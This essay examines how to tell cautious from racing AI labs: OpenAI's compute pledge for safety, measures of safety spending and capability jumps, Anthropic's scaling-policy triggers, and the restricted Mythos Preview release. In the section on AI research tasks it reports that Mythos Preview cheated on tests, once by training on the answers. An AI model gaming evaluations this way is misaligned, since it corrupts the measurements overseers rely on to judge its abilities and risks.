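The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge implies forty times as much compute as the least generous. Some of the press adopted the generous reading, including the South China Morning Post, which described the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. That reading is wrong because the pledge covered only compute "secured to date", but OpenAI did little to correct it.

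In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it was upholding the commitment, which covered the resources it had secured by July 2023 and ran over several years. It added that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team, but it gave no percentage. Altman's public statement, quoted by NDTV, described the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" and did not mention the 2023 cutoff or the four-year period.

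OpenAI's point about the team is fair, since its 2023 announcement said it expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence. But "safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT.

If OpenAI owed 5% of *C* in the first year, it broke the promise by providing only the reported 1% to 2%. If most of the compute was due at the end, OpenAI was still on schedule when it dissolved the team. The four years run until July 2027, and if the fleet is 27 times as large as it was, OpenAI could deliver all 0.2*C* in the final year with about 0.7% of its capacity. A promise barely constrains a lab if nobody can show it has been broken until it has almost expired. A lab would find it much harder to outgrow a commitment to a share of its current compute, reported every year.

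### What counts as safety work

Even a lab that wanted to give an honest percentage would have to decide what counts as safety work. An imaginary lab with 100 units of compute uses 40 to serve customers, including 3 to run classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers for misuse. Of the 60 units that go to research and development, 1 goes to alignment research, 1 to tests for dangerous abilities, 10 to training that makes the model both safer and more useful, and 48 to everything else.

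| What the lab counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 1% | 1.7% |
| Alignment research and dangerous-capability tests | 2% | 3.3% |
| Both of these and training that also improves the product | 12% | 20% |
| All of these and classifiers | 15% | Not applicable |

This lab could truthfully report 1% or 20% without moving a single chip.

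Alignment research is the most informative of these categories, because much of it earns nothing for years and a lab in a hurry can postpone it. Compute for dangerous-capability tests rises with the number of models a lab releases, so a lab that releases models more often might look more careful. Compute for classifiers is a similarly flawed measure because it grows with customer traffic. It also falls when engineers make the classifiers more efficient, so a lab could halve it without losing accuracy and then report a lower safety share.

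Training compute is the hardest to divide between safety and capabilities. In 2017, one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI began developing a way to align AI by training it on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei then wanted to try the technique on a language model that people could talk to, but OpenAI's existing model was too limited, so the safety project became a reason to build a bigger one. The same technique later helped make ChatGPT a product. One could reasonably count the compute for this work as safety, capabilities or both.

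Labs argue from cases like this that safety and capability work can't be cleanly separated. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote of the need for "harmony of safety and capabilities". As Kahn describes their plan, OpenAI would focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI also said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

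Researchers who work alongside the people training a model probably have more influence on it than a separate team would. But the reorganisation removed the only budget that outsiders could compare with the promise.

The argument holds for training but is much weaker elsewhere. Experiments on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, or on reading a model's internal workings, have an obvious main purpose. OpenAI gives its teams compute budgets every quarter, so it must know how much goes to the teams that mainly do this work. It has also sorted compute by purpose, as it did for its Astra-class experiments after the Hugging Face breach. A lab could publish how much compute it gives to teams whose main job is safety and state that the figure excludes safety work done by others. The figure would be an underestimate, but it would still show a trend if the lab calculated it the same way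 each year.

Comparing labs' safety shares also requires measuring their total compute in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mainly rent theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind's parent company, Google, owns an enormous number of chips, but uses many of them for other work. If Google DeepMind used a fifth of Google's chips and gave 5% of its own compute to safety, its safety work would take up 5% of Google DeepMind's compute but only 1% of Google's.

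### What the labs disclose

For its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to name its technical safety teams and give the number of full-time technical staff in each, counting nobody twice. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from more fundamental research. The answers were thin:

| Company | Safety teams named | Technical staff |
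|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | Not given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center, for immediate product safety | More than 10 |

The published survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind. Only Z.ai gave a number, and it had the least safety work to report. The American labs may worry that rivals would use staff numbers to recruit or to guess at their plans, but a total for each lab would reveal little. Since both cautious and racing labs seem to prefer silence, the missing numbers are almost no help in telling them apart, though a lab that published its number would deserve some credit.

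Staff numbers would be a useful but imperfect substitute for compute. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, so judging by headcount, OpenAI would have seemed to be investing in the problem while it was refusing the team chips. Departures can be more revealing. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI's research on the safety of AGI (AI about as capable as people), including cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, said the departures had decimated the group. Researchers leave for many reasons, but when so many leave one kind of work within months, that is a reason to ask what they were unable to do there.

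Outsiders have tried counting publications as well. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles of each lab's research outputs and used a language model to estimate how likely each one was to be about safety. Anyone can repeat this method at little expense. However, labs have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so safety's share of published research is probably higher than its share of all research. Labs are also hard to compare this way, because Google DeepMind keeps an index of papers, while the OpenAI and Anthropic entries come from posts on their websites. Outsiders could also track the proportion of safety roles in job advertisements, using the daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, though a lab can advertise a job for months without filling it.

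The richest new source is a financial filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company submitted in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It describes the company's legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, but that duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so each 1% that went to safety would be worth $8 billion over the life of the contracts. His ten main points from the filing include no figure for safety spending. He thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

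That is weak evidence of racing, because a company addressing investors has good reason to sound like a normal business, whatever it does in practice. But a figure for the share of compute that goes to safety work would be more believable in a prospectus than in a blog post, because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus.

The share of compute that a lab gives to safety can fall even as the amount grows. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold each year. If the company doubled its spending on safety compute each year, the safety share would still halve annually. Critics could accurately cite the falling share while Anthropic accurately cited the growing amount. The share is the better indicator of priorities, but the amount determines how many experiments researchers can run.

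OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and to technical work on "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. This money could do a lot of good, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI is racing, because OpenAI didn't say how much would go to safety, and funding outside researchers doesn't reduce the number of chips available for the company's next training run.

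The most useful disclosure might be the share of compute requests that a lab approves, reported separately for safety teams and for everyone else. If a lab approved 30% of safety requests and 70% of the others, outsiders would learn something about its priorities without learning how much compute it has. Safety teams might respond by asking for more than they need, but product teams would have the same incentive. The best time to compare the two rates would be just after a rival's success, when a racing lab would move chips from safety to its main product and a cautious one would try to keep them on safety work.

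### Proposals for a minimum share

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and co-authors wrote in *Science* in 2024 that major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. GovAI has also suggested a minimum level of safety investment.

A third is far above anything reported at a frontier lab. It's at least 16 times the 1% to 2% that Superalignment reportedly received, though that comparison is unfair to OpenAI because Bengio and his co-authors meant whole budgets and a much wider range of work. For the imaginary lab above, the distance from a third depends heavily on what counts as safety work. If the lab could count training that also improves the product, it would be at 20% of research and development and would need to raise its safety compute by two-thirds. If it could count only alignment research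 and dangerous-capability tests, it would need ten times as much.

The case for requiring labs to use a minimum share of their compute for safety follows from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut precautions to get ahead. If only one lab moved a third of its research compute to safety, it would fall behind. If every lab had to do so, none would lose its place, and the whole field would move more slowly. A voluntary minimum wouldn't have this effect, because the lab most eager to win would be the first to ignore it.

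Coding agents now do a growing part of the research at these labs, so a safety team can turn extra compute directly into extra research labour. This weakens the objection that good ideas and good researchers may be scarcer than chips, in which case a compute floor would lead to a lot of pointless experiments. That was a reasonable worry about a team of 25 in 2023. The agents still need people to choose the questions and check the answers, which puts some limit on how fast such a team could expand.

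Relabelling is the more serious problem. A lab required to devote a third of its compute to safety could meet much of that requirement by classifying ordinary training as safety work. A workable rule would need a narrow definition of safety work, probably with a lower percentage to match, and an auditor who could inspect records of which team ran each job and how many chips it used. If a lab rents its compute, the auditor could also check the total against the cloud providers' bills.

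## How far does each release move capability forward?

Most of the compute that a lab doesn't spend on safety work or customers goes to making its next model more capable. People often confuse two measures of the resulting gain. A lab's own jump is the gain over its last model. The frontier jump is the gain over the best model anyone had already released. Only the frontier jump shows whether a lab is advancing the frontier, because a lab that has fallen behind can make a very large own jump just by catching up, without surpassing the best existing model.

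In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users because of its skill at attacking software. In May it wrote that its new Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers may still have found Opus 4.8 a clear step up, since they had never had Mythos Preview. A measure of frontier jumps should therefore include restricted releases if the aim is to find out who is advancing the field, but not if the aim is to find out how much the public must adapt to at once.

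### Three yardsticks

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. Making two years of such progress in one year would raise it 81-fold (9 × 9). Outsiders can't calculate effective compute for a real model because labs keep their methods secret. It also gives little idea of which abilities a model will have.

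The Epoch Capabilities Index measures results instead. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks using item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness α, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of the theory, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

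The Epoch Capabilities Index rates models' capability and tests' difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI finds the ratings that best fit all the known scores together. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150.

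In the formula, a test saturates when *C* is far above *D*. The curve is then almost flat, so a much better model scores only slightly higher. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the index needs a steady supply of harder ones. Its points are also only as meaningful as the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

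METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and has the AI attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is one half.

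GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from index scores with data on how AI performs inside two labs. At an 80% success rate, the inferred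 horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Time horizons may therefore increase much more than models' ability to do workplace tasks.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so this is a smaller problem for the models of 2026, whose horizons are hours long.

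### Comparing a jump with the trend

A jump looks large or small depending on how long the lab took to make it. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend, the expected rise over *t* months is a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

A model released two months after the last should therefore have a horizon about 1.5 times as long. To go the other way and turn a factor *F* into months of progress, the formula is

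months of trend = 3.6 × log₂ F

A threefold rise takes 5.7 months at the trend rate, so a lab that managed it in two months would have moved nearly three times as fast as the field.

The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling every seven months since 2019. On that older, slower trend, the same threefold rise is worth 11 months of progress. The slower trend makes a jump look more alarming and the faster one makes it look more routine, so critics and labs can each choose the trend that suits their case. The recent trend also includes the large jumps themselves, which makes each of them look more normal.

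Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out 2.4 months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 2.4 times as long. The trend predicts a factor of 1.6 over that period, and a factor of 2.4 would normally take 4.7 months. Opus 4.6 also doubled the horizon of GPT-5.2, the best earlier model on this list, in under two months. By this measure, its gains over both Opus 4.5 and the previous frontier came at about twice the trend rate.

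Time horizon estimates are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Such errors shift most models' horizons in the same direction, so the ratio between two horizons is more reliable than either horizon alone.

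### Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview had kept to the trend, its horizon would have been 12 × 1.47, or nearly 18 hours. But METR posted its result for an early version of the model in May 2026, and the same day it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then. So the horizon couldn't distinguish a model on trend from one far above it. METR has since added longer tasks.

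That leaves the benchmark scores. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares some of Anthropic's results with those for Opus 4.6 or the next-best model. The last column of the table below converts the scores to odds, as item response theory effectively does. For example, going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Compared with | Gain in points | Odds rise by a factor of |
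|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks (searching very long texts) | 80% | Opus 4.6, 38.7% | 41.3 | 6.3 |
| CyberGym (exploiting software flaws) | 83.1% | Opus 4.6, 66.6% | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| HLE (expert questions, with tools) | 64.7% | Opus 4.6, 53.1% | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | 82% | GPT-5.4, 75.1% | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3% | 0.2 | 1.04 |

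On GraphWalks and HLE, Opus 4.6 was the next-best model, so Anthropic's own jump and the frontier jump were the same. On the coding and science tests, a rival had outscored Opus 4.6, so the frontier jump was smaller than Anthropic's own. The gain on GPQA was tiny, probably because the test is saturated. A model could also score well because it had seen the questions in training. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the system card's benchmark chapter, Anthropic checked for this and dropped one benchmark because it couldn't rule out that possibility.

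The system card also gives results for three generations on AI research tasks, which show whether the April step was unusual for Anthropic:

| Task | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Speeding up low-level chip code | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
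| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Mythos Preview improved on both predecessors in all four tests, while Opus 4.6 did worse than its own predecessor on two. But Opus 4.6 brought the larger gain in training speed, a factor of 2.1 compared with 1.5 for Mythos Preview. On chip code, Anthropic got a 427× speedup from Opus 4.6 with an experimental scaffold, which beats Mythos Preview's result with the standard one, so changing the software around the model helped as much as changing the model. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had cheated in two new ways during these tests, once by training on the answers, and excluded those attempts.

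Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated network attack, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* compared it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the trend on such tests and found that both models could be exactly on trend or several months ahead. GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days after the Mythos Preview system card, so any lead Anthropic had on these tests was probably short.

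The gain looks bigger across all benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own index scores, puts the two-month gain at over eight months of normal progress in its title and about half a year in its opening. On those figures, Anthropic moved three or four times as fast as its earlier trend.

### How Anthropic tracks its own trend

Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic has published an estimate of how quickly its models are improving. It applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It plots the scores of the models that set a new high for the company against time. Then it picks a date and fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means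 the rate of progress has doubled.

Anthropic tried three break dates and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because the lines are fitted to only a few models, and most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which introduced the underlying method, calls its way of detecting accelerations ad hoc and reports many false alarms on synthetic data. The bend in Anthropic's curve could also be a false alarm, although Anthropic found the ratio fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks.

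In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check, based on eleven weeks its staff spent looking at internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers can see only part of the support for METR's conclusion.

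The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is a measurement error. A lab's own trend can also steepen because the lab is catching up, just as its own jump can exceed its frontier jump.

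It matters whether the bend is a single jump or a lasting change of speed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data well. A bigger type of model could produce such a jump, which might not recur soon, but a steeper slope makes every later release a larger step unless the lab also releases more often.

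In April Anthropic said that people, not AI, had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. Its staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help them roughly ten times as much to double the overall rate of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by November METR was guessing that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

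Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger speedup in research labour. Progress also comes from more training compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, a gain in labour counts only as its square root, so labour must speed up by 2² to 3², or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain by then, which is enough by her estimate but far below the roughly fortyfold gain implied by Anthropic's April estimate. If Cotra's figure is closer, much of Anthropic's extra speed comes from its tools, and fast progress alone is weak evidence that the company has hurried its people or skipped precautions.

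### Jump size as a trigger for testing

A lab can also commit to testing whenever capability has risen by a set amount. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements (changes made after the main training run). The earlier limit was three months, which Anthropic said had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

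That explanation is reasonable, since METR says a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. But a lab that only wanted fewer interruptions could give the same explanation. If published assessments became noticeably deeper after the change, that would support Anthropic's account.

The compute rule had the advantage of speeding up with the lab. At Anthropic's example rate of ninefold a year, effective compute quadruples in

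log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 years

or 7.6 months, by which time the six-month limit has usually applied already. At 81-fold a year it quadruples in 3.8 months, so the lab has to test more often. The weakness is that only the lab can calculate when it has reached the limit.

Neither trigger remains in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must publish risk reports every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

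The policy gives no number for "significantly". A system card can count as a public analysis, so the standard of comparison can rise with each release. If five models in a row each have a horizon 1.3 times the last, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.7, even though no single release is an obvious leap. The regular risk reports should reveal this, but at the doubled rate, effective compute rises ninefold in six months, which is more than twice the old limit.

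The speed of progress still appears in the policy as a danger sign. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due largely to AI doing the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She quotes the company's share prospectus, in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

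### Small steps and large ones

Small steps in capability may be a sign of either caution or racing. If a model is only slightly better than one that people have used for months, testers know roughly what to look for, and surprises should be small. But labs in a race may also take small steps, because each releases whatever it has as soon as it beats the last model. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models have recently improved by about 29 AECI points a year. With a release every 26 days, the average step is about 2 points, which took about 49 days at the earlier rate of progress. So a lab can keep its steps small while leaving testers about half as long to study each one.

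A large jump in capability may be reckless, because it takes the lab far beyond anything it has experience with. But a lab that holds models back also makes large jumps. If it skips every second release while its research continues at the same speed, each jump doubles in size. The two cases differ in the ratio of the months a jump would take at the trend rate to the months it actually took. A ratio near 1 means that a large jump came from waiting. Mythos Preview's ratio is 3 or 4, so waiting doesn't explain the size of its jump.

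The public had longer to adjust. General users first got a Mythos-level model when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, four months after Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 was no stronger than Mythos Preview, they got six to eight months of progress in four. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of what that step meant in practice. It describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a training program with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, but a speed-up, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit.

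The size of a jump is weak evidence by itself, because a lab may not know how good a model will be until it has trained it. The lab's response is better evidence. A cautious lab would test a model longer after a six-month jump than after a one-month jump, while a racing lab would give both the same two weeks. Anthropic's record is mixed. It restricted Mythos Preview, the larger jump, but released Opus 4.6 to everyone even though that model had more than doubled its predecessor's time horizon. It also relied mainly on a staff survey to judge Opus 4.6's ability to do research.

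## Has a lab ever held a model back at real cost to itself?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public after its jump in capability, and Amodei has since cited that decision in the company's defence. Such a decision is promising evidence of caution, because a racing lab would usually release a finished model that it has already paid to train and that customers are waiting to buy. But labs also delay models that are unfinished, too expensive to run or not good enough, and a company can describe any of these delays as caution.

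A refusal to release a model is strong evidence of caution if it meets four conditions. The lab must have chosen it freely and lost revenue or competitive position as a result. The lab must also have stated a safety reason and a condition for release beforehand, because it is easy to find a safety reason afterwards. Finally, no commercial motive should explain the decision equally well. Real cases meet these conditions to different degrees, so grading them pass or fail would lose information.

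### Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic for the first time published a system card for a model, Mythos Preview, without putting the model on general sale. Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. An attacker who got the model that week could have found many of the same flaws before they were fixed.

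Anthropic gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model for cybersecurity work only. It gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The participants shared up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model.

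Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview notes in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks covered by that policy to be low. It was therefore more cautious than its rules required, which counts in its favour. But this also means the restriction was a one-off judgement that outsiders could not have predicted from the policy or held the company to.

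Rivals' models trailed Mythos Preview on most of the published tests when Anthropic decided to restrict it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, even a racing team takes more precautions when it has a comfortable lead, so restraint in early April doesn't distinguish a cautious lab from a racing one very well. The following weeks are more informative, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, which was close to Mythos Preview on hacking tests, and Anthropic kept its own model restricted for another 47 days. Anthropic did have other new models to sell during that time, as it launched Opus models in April and May.

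The decision to restrict the model accounts for about nine weeks of what Amodei has called a four-month hold. Anthropic's staff got an early version on February 24, and the public got Fable 5 on June 9, 105 days (three and a half months) later. For the first six weeks, Anthropic was still testing the model and might not have released it anyway.

### What changed before Fable 5

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Seven days later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

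Fable 5 was a new model, not Mythos Preview with filters added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to vetted partners and was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but after nine weeks the public had a model of the same class for most purposes other than hacking.

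The main new safeguards were classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. Anthropic set them broadly enough that they also catch many harmless requests, and said they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks, which annoyed some business customers. These precautions made the product worse but took little extra time. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

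The statements of June 2 and June 9 are hard to reconcile, but they don't necessarily contradict each other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. The safeguards were probably in final testing on June 2, and whoever wrote that they didn't exist yet may have meant that they weren't finished. A less charitable reading is that the company had already chosen the date. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the guardrails.

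The test results were good but limited. Outsiders competing for a bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find nothing in *n* hours, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 hours, that is one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of work, which ten attackers working eight hours a day would complete within five days. Other testers added thousands of hours, which lowers the possible rate, but UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. Anthropic had already said that no safeguard is perfect and that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch. That aim is reasonable, but a lab in less of a hurry might still have given UK AISI a few more weeks. Because the April condition had no pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the June safeguards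 met it.

### Commercial reasons to wait

OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had held Mythos back because it lacked compute, as Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors, but the explanation is a serious one. If a lab's chips are already busy, every chip-hour it gives to a new model comes from an old one. The revenue it loses by withholding the new model is then

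loss per chip-hour = p₁/k₁ − p₂/k₂

where *p* is the price of a million tokens, *k* is the chip-hours needed to produce them, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the new model and the old one. Mythos Preview was priced at five times as much as Opus 4.8. If it also needed five times as many chip-hours, the two terms are equal and Anthropic lost no revenue at all by restricting it. Fable 5 then came out at 40% of Mythos Preview's price, as it might if the company had been waiting for a version it could afford to serve.

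Anthropic was clearly short of capacity in June. It included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which it planned to charge by use until it had the capacity to restore the model. But this also shows that when Anthropic is short of chips and willing to release a model, it charges more and sets limits. It could have done the same in April by selling Mythos Preview to anyone who would pay $25 and $125. A chip shortage may well explain some of the timing, but it doesn't explain why customers who did get the model could use it only for cybersecurity. It would help to know when the safeguards passed their tests and when Anthropic had enough chips for a general release. If the safeguards were ready weeks before the chips, OpenAI's explanation was right.

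A second explanation is publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* finds elements of a publicity stunt in the launch and argues that a company whose model is ahead has little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepares the model for sale. Even a true warning that a product is too powerful to sell is good advertising, especially for a company about to go public.

Anthropic didn't fully control the publicity, because Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak. The Decoder reports that independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Publicity would be a better explanation for holding the model back if outsiders had failed to reproduce its abilities, or if Anthropic had opened it to everyone once the news coverage faded.

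Anthropic may instead have been selling to the richest customers first, as publishers do with hardbacks. The price fell from $25 and $125 in April to $10 and $50 in June, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the latest version. The $100 million of free credits may also have been less generous than they looked, because they cost Anthropic at most $40 million if running Mythos Preview cost no more than Fable 5's price.

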